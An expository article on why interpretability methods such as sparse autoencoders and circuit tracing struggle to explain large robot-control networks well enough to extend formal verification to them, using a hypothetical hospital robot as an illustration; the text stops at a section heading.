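# The limits of interpretability in large neural networks, and why such networks are hard to combine with formally verified control software

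## Learned controllers, explanations and proofs

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computation produces its outputs. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system meets its specification (a precise statement of what the system must or must not do) for every input in a stated set. The two fields developed mostly separately. Much interpretability research concerns large language models, while verification came out of computer science and the engineering of safety-critical machines such as aircraft. The fields now meet in robotics. Large networks derived from language models control the movements of many robots, but engineers still write the underlying software that drives the motors, working from written requirements and sometimes proving that the code meets them.

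It is hard to understand the inside of a neural network well enough to extend the proof to cover it and so trust the whole machine. The reasons depend on how controllers, networks and proofs work.

### Controllers and the closed loop

A controller is the software that turns sensor readings and goals into commands for a machine's motors or control surfaces (the movable flaps of an aircraft). For example, a controller might hold one joint of a robot arm at 90 degrees. Many times a second, it reads the joint's angle, subtracts it from 90, multiplies the difference by a fixed number k and commands the motor to turn by the result. This cycle, in which each command changes what the sensors read next and the new readings determine the next command, is called the closed loop.

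A one-line proof shows that this loop converges. Let e be the remaining error. If the joint turns exactly as far as commanded, the error after one cycle is e − ke, or (1 − k)e. For any k between 0 and 2, the factor 1 − k lies between −1 and 1, so the error shrinks towards zero from every starting angle, without any need to test them. A slipping gear would violate the assumption that the joint turns as commanded, and the proof would no longer apply. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a workshop report by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), describes a similar gap in a robot arm for grasping space debris, where requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation conflicted with the limits of the physical hardware.

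An engineer can also read such a controller, since someone chose the meaning of every symbol in it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) starts by contrasting traditional robots, whose models of geometry and control are open to inspection by construction, with robots driven by large networks. Grant, Zhao and Wang write that engineers have no principled method for finding out why a robot of the second kind failed, and can only watch what it does.

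### Neural networks and transformers

A neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of fixed numbers (the weights), adds other fixed numbers, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The numbers a network computes internally for a given input are its activations. After training, the weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations change.

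Two tiny networks in the lecture notes of Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, show how much depends on the weights. Both have two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. One of them computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The terms ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) always add up to x₂, so the output is x₂ plus any amount by which x₁ exceeds it. Anyone can therefore see from the weights that the network computes the larger of its two inputs. The other network has only ten non-zero numbers, including weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13. Given 3 and 2 it outputs 3.049, and given 4 and 9 it outputs 9.026. It evidently does something close to taking the maximum, but as Bollig remarks, it is less clear what it computes.

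Weights of the unreadable kind are what training normally produces. The developers choose the sizes of the layers and a measure of error. An optimisation algorithm then runs the network on examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this a great many times. Nobody picks the individual values, and no document records what each one is for. (Large networks add a further obstacle, superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions.)

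Most language models use a design called the transformer. It cuts its input into tokens, which are short pieces of text or patches of an image, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. In every layer, an attention step moves information between the vectors of different tokens, and then a feed-forward step transforms each vector on its own. Each step adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it, so (leaving out some rescaling) x becomes x + attention(x), and the new x then becomes x + feedforward(x). Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Every later layer takes its input from it, which makes it a natural place to look for what the network represents and to intervene.

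### From a vision-language model to a robot policy

A policy is a learned controller, a network that maps observations to actions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model, a transformer that has learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, traces the term to RT-2, a 2023 model. RT-2's developers wrote robot actions as text tokens and continued the training on both robot recordings and web data, so the model produced movements the same way it produced words. The robot recordings in this field come mainly from people operating robots by remote control.

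Many later models have a separate part that produces the actions. *π0.7* (2026) describes one from the company Physical Intelligence. It starts from Gemma3, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights), and adds an "action expert", a smaller transformer of 860 million parameters that reads the larger model's activations. The model's inputs are up to four camera views with some recent history, the robot's joint positions, and text that can include the task, the current subtask, and the desired speed and quality. The action expert turns random noise into a chunk of 50 successive actions. On a robot that takes 50 commands a second, a chunk lasts one second, but the robot often executes only the beginning before the model runs again. Because the action expert starts from noise, the same scene can lead to somewhat different movements on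 different runs, which matters for proofs about the model's behavior.

The largest VLA is more than a thousand times the size of the smallest, though according to Kadam and Parsa most recent ones have between 3 and 7 billion parameters. The largest, described in *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), adds a trainable action part to a vision-language model with 552 billion parameters, whose weights stay fixed. Only a fraction of those parameters is active for any one token, and half of the language model's layers never run. Even so, the action part reads 5,120 numbers for every token of image and text.

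| Model | Parameters | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.45 billion | not reported |
| GR00T N1 | 2.2 billion | 64 ms per chunk of 16 actions |
| π0 | 3.3 billion | 73 ms per chunk |
| π0.7 | about 5 billion | trained for delays of up to 240 ms |
| OpenVLA | 7 billion | about 6 runs per second |
| RT-2 | 55 billion | 1–3 runs per second |
| ScaleVLA | 552 billion (vision-language model) | 216 ms per chunk |

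The speeds come from different hardware and do not support a ranking, but all of them are slow by the standards of motor control. This is one reason for the usual division of labour. A VLA for handling objects typically outputs target positions for the gripper, a VLA for navigation outputs velocities or waypoints, and in both cases, Kadam and Parsa note, a separate controller executes them. So a large learned network commonly sits on top of a conventional controller already. (Some language-model robots work differently. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, from October 2026, controls robot arms by writing and running control code.)

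### Explaining, testing and proving

Interpretability researchers want to know what internal computation produced an output, testers want to know what happened on the inputs they tried, and people doing formal verification want to know what holds for every input in a stated set. It is possible to know any one of these things about a network without knowing the others, so they are not three grades of the same knowledge with proof at the top.

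Properties of Bollig's unreadable network can be proved without explaining how it works. For example, when both inputs are between 0 and 10, the output is always within 0.86 of the larger input. Each ReLU unit is either on or off. On this range one unit is always on, and the other two have only three possible on/off combinations. Within each combination the network reduces to a linear formula, and so does its error, so the largest error must occur at a corner of the region where that combination applies. The largest error at any corner is 0.853, at the input (10, 0), where the network outputs 10.853. This proves the claim for infinitely many inputs, and no step of the proof requires knowing what the network is for. With only three units, the list of cases nearly explains the network, but with thousands of units a computer would still be checking cases and no person could read the list. Bollig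 shows that an algorithm can in principle settle any such question about a ReLU network, provided that the property can be expressed in linear arithmetic and logic.

Testing could easily have missed that worst case. A test of all 100 pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 10 would find no error above 0.07. Larger errors occur only when x₂ is less than about an eleventh of x₁, because one of the units switches off there, and none of the 100 pairs meets that condition.

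An experiment by Grant and colleagues on π0.5, a VLA with about 3 billion parameters, gives an explanation without a proof. They recorded the model's activations during one task, then wrote them into the network while it received a different scene and instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the robot followed the path of the recorded task. This is good causal evidence that those activations encode a movement towards fixed coordinates in the workspace, not a general notion of the object to pick up. But the explanation is partial, because it puts no bound on where the arm could go in an untested scene. It also transfers poorly to SmolVLA, where the same kind of intervention redirected the robot only 52.1% of the time.

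A controller can score well on tests without an explanation or a proof of its behavior. π0 succeeds in more than 90% of attempts on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. Kadam and Parsa report that its success fell to 0% in a variant called LIBERO-PRO when objects were moved slightly from their training positions. The original score was accurate for the positions tested but gave no sign of this failure. Larger models do somewhat better. When Yu and colleagues changed the objects or surroundings, ScaleVLA's success rate fell from 96.1% on the standard tasks to 45.1%, compared with at most 31.3% for the smaller models under the same changes.

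### A robot in a hospital store

A hypothetical mobile robot arm in a hospital store room illustrates these distinctions. A nurse types a request for a 500 ml bag of saline. A VLA receives the request and the camera images, and a few times a second it outputs where the gripper should go next. Conventional motor software converts those targets into motor currents hundreds of times a second. Engineers built this software so that each part traces back to a written requirement, and they proved, among other things, that no joint exceeds its speed limit, whatever targets the VLA sends.

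Most of this has real counterparts. Farrell and colleagues collect cases that include the Care-O-bot, a domestic assistant in a sensor-equipped house at the University of Hertfordshire. Researchers verified properties of its decision-making by model checking, a method that examines every state a model of the system can reach. In another case, a monitor checked during operation that an overhead robot in a simulated warehouse kept its required distance from a human operator. The important difference is that the Care-O-bot chose what to do using explicit rules, while the hospital robot uses a network with billions of weights. Farrell and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, in which explicit rules and logic are often more transparent and easier to verify, but learned components typically scale better.

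The hospital might want to know that its robot will not strike anyone and that it will bring the right item.

Whether a robot hits someone depends largely on distances, speeds and forces, which its software can measure or limit. An engineer can write a rule such as "when a person is within one metre, the gripper moves no faster than 25 centimetres per second", and the motor software can enforce that limit on any command. A proof that the robot obeys the rule may not need to examine the network's internals. Its main weakness is that something must first detect the person, and the detector is probably another neural network.

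Verifying the motor software does not show that the robot will bring the right item, because nothing in that software refers to saline. If the VLA picks the bag of potassium chloride on the next hook, the verified controller will carry it to the nurse while obeying every speed limit. To prove that the choice is right, someone would first have to define, for every possible camera image, which objects count as a 500 ml bag of saline. Bollig likewise argues that it is extremely hard to define mathematically when an image shows a dog, and that anyone who managed it would probably no longer need the network.

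An explanation of the network looks most useful here. If researchers could find how the VLA represents "saline" and show that the gripper's target depends on that representation, the hospital would have some reason to trust the choice even without a specification. They might also find that the movement is tied to a place, as Grant and colleagues found in π0.5. A policy that reaches for the spot where the saline usually hangs would pass every test in the store as currently stocked, but would bring the wrong bags after someone rearranged the shelves.

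## Why the inside of a network does not read like a program

The weights of a trained network have no labels because developers "specify how models learn, but not what they learn", according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).

Developers specify the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A language model's loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. A robot policy's loss typically grows with the gap between its movements and the recorded ones. Both depend only on outputs, so two networks with the same outputs have the same loss, even if they compute those outputs differently.

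Suppose a layer has to pass on an object's height h and distance d. It could pass on h and d themselves, or it could equally pass on h + d and h − d, because the next layer can recover h as half the sum of those two numbers and d as half their difference. The loss is the same either way, but in the second version neither number is a quantity anyone would name. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that the weights that follow can undo any reversible mixing of a vector's numbers. The paper includes the residual stream of a transformer among the places where this is possible, so there is no reason to expect a single position in it to mean anything.

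The freedom is smaller inside a feed-forward step, where ReLU or a similar function acts on each number separately. Researchers call these units neurons. Mixing h and d before a ReLU changes the result, so training somewhat favors matching one meaning to one neuron. This sometimes happens. For example, researchers have found neurons in an early vision network that clearly detect curves.

### Neurons with several meanings

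Neurons that respond to only one thing seem to be rare in large language models, according to Elhage and colleagues. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Under Barez and colleagues' strict definition, a neuron is polysemantic only if two distinct concepts each activate it strongly and changing its activation alters the model's behaviour with respect to both.

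A neuron in a robot policy might respond both to a closed gripper and to red objects. An engineer who studied it in a kitchen with nothing red would label it "gripper closed", and every test in that kitchen would support the label. The label would be wrong in a store room full of red boxes, because the neuron would respond even when the gripper was open. Switching the neuron off would also disturb how the robot responds to both the closed gripper and red objects.

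Chance accounts for some polysemantic neurons. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a mathematical result that random starting weights can produce them even when there are more neurons than features. The more influential explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to overlap.

### Three features in two dimensions

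In a small example, a layer of two numbers represents three features, say "gripper closed", "drawer open" and "person nearby". Each feature has an arrow of length 1, and the arrows point 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for the gripper, (−0.5, 0.87) for the drawer and (−0.5, −0.87) for the person. When several features are active, the layer holds the sum of their arrows. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of this sum with the feature's arrow, multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results. The dot product of an arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the other arrows it is −0.5.

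| Active features | Stored vector | Gripper readout | Drawer readout | Person readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gripper | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gripper, drawer | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Gripper, person | (0.5, −0.87) | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, the other two each read −0.5. The ReLU sets both to zero, so the output is exactly right. When two are active, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, and the absent feature reads −1, which the ReLU also sets to zero. When all three are active, the arrows cancel and every feature reads zero.

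Elhage and colleagues explain why training would produce such an arrangement. When one feature is active at full strength and all features are equally important, their loss is the squared shortfall of that feature's readout from 1, plus the squares of the unwanted readouts. Storing two features at right angles and dropping the third gives a total loss of 1 across the three features. Without a ReLU, the triangle's total is 1.5, because it has six unwanted readouts of −0.5. Shortening the arrows can reduce this to 1 at best. With a ReLU, the unwanted readouts become zero, and so does the triangle's loss.

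Storing more features than there are dimensions depends on the features being rare. If three features are each active on 1% of inputs, independently of one another, two or more coincide on about 3 inputs in 10,000, but if each is active half the time, they coincide on half of all inputs. Elhage and colleagues saw the effect of rarity when they trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring vectors in a regular pentagon have a dot product of about +0.31, which a ReLU lets through, so the network also needs a negative offset to remove it.

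Real layers have thousands of dimensions, and the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A large layer can therefore represent far more features than it has dimensions, with only slight overlap between most pairs.

The overlap causes two problems for anyone reading the activations. First, each number mixes several features. In the triangle, the first number equals the gripper feature minus half the sum of the drawer and person features. Second, even someone who knows every arrow can misread the vector. Suppose engineers stop the robot whenever the readout for "person nearby" exceeds 0.6. This rule works when the person is the only active feature. If the gripper is also closed, the readout falls to 0.5 and the robot keeps moving. A threshold of 0.4 would fix that case, but if the drawer is open as well, the layer holds the same two zeros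 as it does for an empty scene. The network's later layers also work from those two zeros, so the robot's behaviour could be wrong as well as the engineers' reading.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, concludes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. But a feature can be both rare and safety-critical. If people seldom come near the gripper in the training recordings, giving "person nearby" its own direction would do little to reduce the loss.

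All of this is certain only for small networks trained on artificial data. Elhage and colleagues thought it was very unclear how much would carry over to real networks, and Barez and colleagues still list superposition as a hypothesis.

### Sparse autoencoders

If the hypothesis is roughly right, a layer resembles a compressed version of a much wider layer in which every feature has its own neuron. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to recover the wider layer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe a typical design from Google. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and save its activation vector x at one place in the network. The SAE's encoder turns x into a much longer list f, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

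f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The W's are tables of weights and the b's are offsets. The function σ passes on a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. Each entry of f has its own direction, stored as a column of W_dec, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active entries, each scaled by its activation. Training reduces the loss

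‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀,

where the first term is the reconstruction error and ‖f‖₀ counts the non-zero entries. The constant λ sets the price of each active entry. The dictionaries in *Gemma Scope 2* have between about 16,000 and a million entries, and the targets for how many should be active at once range from 10 to 150.

In the triangle, an SAE with three entries could learn the three arrows and rebuild any single feature exactly. But a fourth entry meaning "gripper closed and drawer open" would rebuild that combination with one active entry instead of two, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The learned entries therefore depend on λ and the size of the dictionary as well as on the network. McDougall and colleagues call the entries "latents" to distinguish them from the features that the model supposedly contains.

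The entries have no names. Software collects the inputs that activate an entry and summarises what they have in common, which Ladner and Althoff (2026) call automatic labelling in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They also found that swapping words for synonyms can change which entries are most active. A label describes when an entry is active, but to find out what the entry does, researchers have to change its activation and watch the model's output.

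SAEs now work on very large models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues used them to extract features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). The interpretability company Goodfire later trained SAEs on DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters (*Under the hood of a reasoning model*). By May 2026 it had also trained them on Kimi K2 Thinking, which has more than a trillion. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* reports that this took activations from a single layer for 3 billion tokens, about 33 terabytes after compression.

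*Gemma Scope 2* covers smaller models more thoroughly, with SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. One of the five is the 4-billion-parameter size that π0.7 starts from, although the SAEs describe the language model and not the robot policy built on it. Google DeepMind (2025) put the data stored for the project at about 110 petabytes. In a statement quoted in Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*, it also said that the tools have over a trillion parameters in total. That is more than ten times the roughly 89 billion parameters in the five models, counting a base and a chat version of each, although many of the tools duplicate others with different settings.

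### Tracing a path from input to output

An SAE lists what a network represents at one point, but not how the network computed it. Tracing an entry through a feed-forward step is difficult because the entry is spread over many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders in 2024 to address this. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it takes the input of a feed-forward step and learns to produce the step's output, so it can replace the step.

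Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used such stand-ins to connect features into a path. They trained a transcoder that spans all the layers of a model, so that a feature computed in one layer can contribute directly to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and every later one. Substituting it for all the feed-forward steps gives a "replacement model". For a single prompt, they then fix the attention patterns at the values the original model computed, and add whatever the transcoder got wrong as a separate error term. The result now matches the original output exactly, and the influence of one feature on another reduces to a multiplication:

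contribution of s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t).

The contributions to t add up to its total input. These contributions can be drawn as a graph that runs from the prompt to the output token and shows which features led to which. The full graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt. An algorithm removes the least influential parts, which typically cuts the number of features tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. That still leaves hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links, which the researchers group by hand.

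Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 + 59. Their graph shows one path that computes the last digit through a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", and others that estimate the total at around 92. Together these paths give 95. To check this, the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6. The model answered 98, as though it now computed the last digit from 9 + 9 but kept the same estimate of the total. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91, so the graph captures the outline of the method but misses some of the detail.

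The largest of these transcoders, for Haiku, had 30 million features. On a smaller model with 18 layers, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original for half of the test prompts, so the error terms are necessary. Those terms have no incoming links, so whatever passes through them stays unexplained. The graphs also show that information moved from one word to another, but not why attention moved it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives a constructed case in which the method presents a long chain of steps as a short one.

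Each graph explains one token of one response. Barez and colleagues note that behaviour spread over many tokens remains hard to trace. That would be a serious limit for a robot, because a single rollout can involve hundreds of commands, each depending on how the scene has changed.

### Full access to the weights

Anyone with the weights of an open model can compute every activation exactly, repeat the computation, and change any number to see what happens. No biologist has that kind of access to a brain. One could therefore argue that the network is already transparent and that all this effort to interpret it is unnecessary.

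The argument is right about access, and formal verification depends on that access. But to understand a network, a person needs a description short enough to follow. Reading the roughly 5 billion parameters of π0.7 at one per second would take about 160 years, and the reader would still not understand the robot. Bollig's network of three ReLU units is readable because it has a shorter description, "the larger of the two inputs", that is easy to find from the weights.

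*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Anthropic, 2026) shows how little a trained network can resemble a program. The researchers took a single-layer model with 2.9 million parameters and rewrote it as direct links between units that a person can interpret: tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. This produced about 331 million links, over a hundred times the original number of parameters. The units all connect through a residual stream of only 256 numbers, so their directions overlap and almost every unit is linked to almost every other.

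Many of these links are misleading. For example, the model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, in which the final E follows the token "IN". But the strongest direct link from "IN" to any output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This link is a by-product of the overlap, and other contributions outweigh it, so reading the largest weights first would turn up a rule that never helps the model.

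Deleting the least effective 70% of the links raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the usual unit for this loss), and deleting 85% raised it by 0.1. The remaining 15% still amounted to about 50 million links, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. The researchers suspect that a better choice of units would leave fewer links.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes these stray links as a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining the whole model. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use an explanation in a proof, where single examples are not enough. Goodfire's *Interpreting LM parameters* describes an alternative that splits the weights themselves into components and requires that any combination of the components an input does not need can be removed. It applies to both attention and feed-forward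 steps, which have been hard to treat alike with methods based on activations.

### Networks trained to be readable

The other option is to train networks that are easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries in each table of weights to zero, and they tightened this limit until about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily spread one concept over many other neurons.

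They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task they removed as many internal units as they could while keeping the error below a fixed level, and froze every removed unit at its average activation. The remaining units formed the circuit for the task, which was about 16 times smaller than the equivalent circuit in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

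One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 units and 9 connections, and a person can check all of it by hand. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention step uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the output.

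The circuit for closing nested lists estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. This average falls as the text gets longer, so the model should close long nested lists incorrectly. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction and found that the model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Understanding the circuit let them predict a failure outside the cases already tested, which is much of why an engineer would want such an explanation.

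A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues report that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, both to train and to run, as an ordinary model of the same ability. They have not managed to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while SmolVLA, a small robot policy, has 450 million parameters. If running time grew in proportion to computation, the low end of that range would increase π0's time per chunk of actions from 73 milliseconds to more than seven seconds, far too slow for a robot working near people. Better software for sparse computation should narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues do not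 expect the gap to close, and they rule out building the most capable models this way.

They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones instead. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between the two models' activations. When they altered the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark and translated the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark. They propose doing this for a narrow but important set of inputs, which would take far less work than explaining a whole model. For a robot, one such set might be scenes with a person within reach.

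Researchers do not yet know whether complex behaviour has a short description. Gao and colleagues allow that more capable models may work in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Barez and colleagues are more hopeful and regard the present limits as open challenges, not fundamental barriers. So far, people can fully read only the circuits for tasks like matching quotation marks, which are much simpler than finding a bag of saline on a shelf.

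## Testing whether an explanation is true of the network

Suppose researchers tell the hospital that its robot picks up saline because a "saline" feature in one layer of the VLA sets the gripper's target. The explanation is short and plausible, but the network may do something else. Before relying on it, the hospital would want four things:

- The explanation should be faithful, meaning that it matches the computation the network actually performs. The usual test runs only the components that the explanation names (the circuit), holds all the others at fixed values, and compares the output with that of the whole network.
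- It should be complete, with nothing important left out. One test removes the circuit and keeps the rest. If the robot still finds the saline, it has another way of doing so.
- It should be stable. If the lighting changes slightly and the robot behaves as before, the explanation should stay the same too.
- It should be unique, so that no conflicting explanation passes the same tests.

The results of all these tests depend on which inputs they cover. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, measured how much this matters for a small classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier takes each image as 16 blocks, each with one of four values, and Simas asked how many blocks it needs to give the same answers as it does with all 16. Eleven were enough for the 510 distinct test images, but it needed 15 for all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible images. An engineer who relied on the test images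 would have dismissed four blocks that can change the answer. Simas could cover every possible image because the classifier is a decision tree, which sorts them into a manageable number of groups with one answer each. Large transformers lack this structure, so researchers nearly always test explanations of them on samples of inputs.

### The error that sparse autoencoders leave

Researchers commonly judge an SAE's reconstruction x̂ by its explained variance, which is 1 if the reconstruction is perfect and 0 if it is no better than always guessing the average activation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 entries on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and got an explained variance of about 0.85. Because variance is a squared quantity, the error at that score is still typically 39% (√0.15) as long as the activation's distance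 from the average.

To measure the effect of the error, researchers replace the original activations x with x̂ and record how much the model's loss rises. They often divide this rise by the rise from replacing x with zeros. This ratio can make the error look small because replacing x with zeros damages the model so badly. If zeros raised the loss by 10 nats and the reconstruction raised it by 0.1, the ratio would be only 1%. Yet deleting 85% of the links in Anthropic's rewritten one-layer model also raised the loss by 0.1 nats. The average rise over ordinary text can also be small even when the loss rises sharply on a few important inputs.

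In a March 2025 study, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for such a loss when detecting harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. The baseline was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations with weights fitted to labelled examples. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the test prompts used jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's refusals) that the training prompts did not include. The score was the chance that a random harmful prompt ranks above a random harmless one, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

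The linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single SAE entry could not fit the training set. A combination of about 20 entries fitted it and also worked on unseen prompts of the same kind, but did clearly worse on the new kinds of prompt. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues had expected the SAE combination to generalize better than the linear probe, because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

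They also trained a probe on the SAE's full reconstruction. Compared with a probe trained on the original activations, it scored 0.0018 lower on familiar kinds of prompts and 0.048 lower on new ones. The information the SAE discarded therefore mattered mainly when the inputs were unfamiliar, which is when a robot's operators would most want to know what the robot was doing.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected to part of the interpretation. Even an SAE that split the activations perfectly might not give better classifiers, because "harmful intent" may not reduce to a few concepts. The weak results with 20 entries may therefore be poor evidence about whether SAEs are complete. This seems right, and Smith and colleagues also list it as a possibility. But it does not explain why the probe did worse on the full reconstruction, where it could use everything the SAE had kept.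 *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, from a separate group, likewise reports that SAE-based probes did not consistently beat baselines under difficult conditions.

The SAEs did help in one respect, by revealing a flaw in the data. An entry for question marks separated the two classes well, and the researchers realised that only their harmless examples contained questions. They fixed this before training the probes, so the SAEs contributed to the probes' excellent scores.

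None of this shows whether the entries correspond to features that the network uses, since nobody has a list of the true ones. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the SAEs the right number of entries and of active entries. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs reached an explained variance of 0.71, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth recovered 43%, compared with 99.9% when all features were equally common. With unequal frequencies, the features the SAEs found were almost all among the most common, so an SAE could miss a rare feature such as "person nearby" even if the network represents it.

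### Labels that fit an untrained network

A language model usually writes the labels for an SAE's entries and grades them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used a version in which the grader receives an entry's label and some text with certain words marked, and judges whether the marked words are the ones that activate the entry. A high score means the label predicts when the entry is active.

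Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Although the random copies cannot do anything useful with language, their scores overlapped with those of the trained versions in the largest model. The trained and random scores were easier to tell apart in the smallest models. A control that represented each word with new random numbers every time it appeared scored close to chance, so the grader was not giving everything high scores.

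This is probably because a random network still passes on information about which word it received, so an SAE can have an entry for the word "valve", and the label "the word valve" will be accurate. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the standard score does not measure. In the trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, but in the random models they did not.

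Changing an entry and watching the model's output is not clearly a stricter test. Korznikov and colleagues tried this with SAEs whose entries were partly random. These SAEs scored 0.73 on targeted edits, against 0.72 for fully trained SAEs, and 0.87 on the quality of labels, against 0.90. In the least restricted version, each entry's direction started at random and could turn by at most 37 degrees during training. Training could therefore supply up to 36% of the direction's squared length, so I would not conclude that ordinary SAEs learn nothing. But a good score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features.

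### How often circuit tracing gives a satisfying account

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the circuit-tracing method of Ameisen and colleagues to many kinds of prompt. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph for this prompt shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones instead, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the intermediate step is real. The same graph also includes a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so the two-step route is only part of the mechanism.

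Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and say that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is their own judgement about prompts they selected, and no comparable figure exists for a robot policy.

The gaps make it hard to show that something is absent. In about half of the rhyming poems they examined, the researchers found that Haiku activated features for a line's final word before starting the line. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features. An engineer who searched a robot policy for a dangerous mechanism and found nothing would face the same uncertainty.

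A graph can also contain steps that the model does not perform, which Lindsey and colleagues call mechanistic unfaithfulness. Interventions catch some of these errors. However, the procedure holds the activations before a chosen layer at set values, so direct effects before that layer agree with the graph automatically and are not evidence for it. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's final output, where agreement is not automatic.

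Other ways of finding circuits have had mixed results too. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, from 2024, tested whether six published circuits preserved the behaviour, confined it to one part of the model and contained nothing unnecessary. The circuits that people had built into a model by hand met all three criteria, while those that researchers had discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

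Circuit explanations can also be unstable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes earlier work in which choosing different but equivalent examples of a concept, or paraphrasing the prompts, produced substantially different circuits. In experiments on image networks, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026) found that even infinitesimal changes to the input could make a circuit chosen by sampling stop matching the network. Ladner and Althoff point out that a network can itself respond differently to a paraphrase, so some of the instability may reflect real changes in the network's behavior.

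### Several circuits for one behaviour

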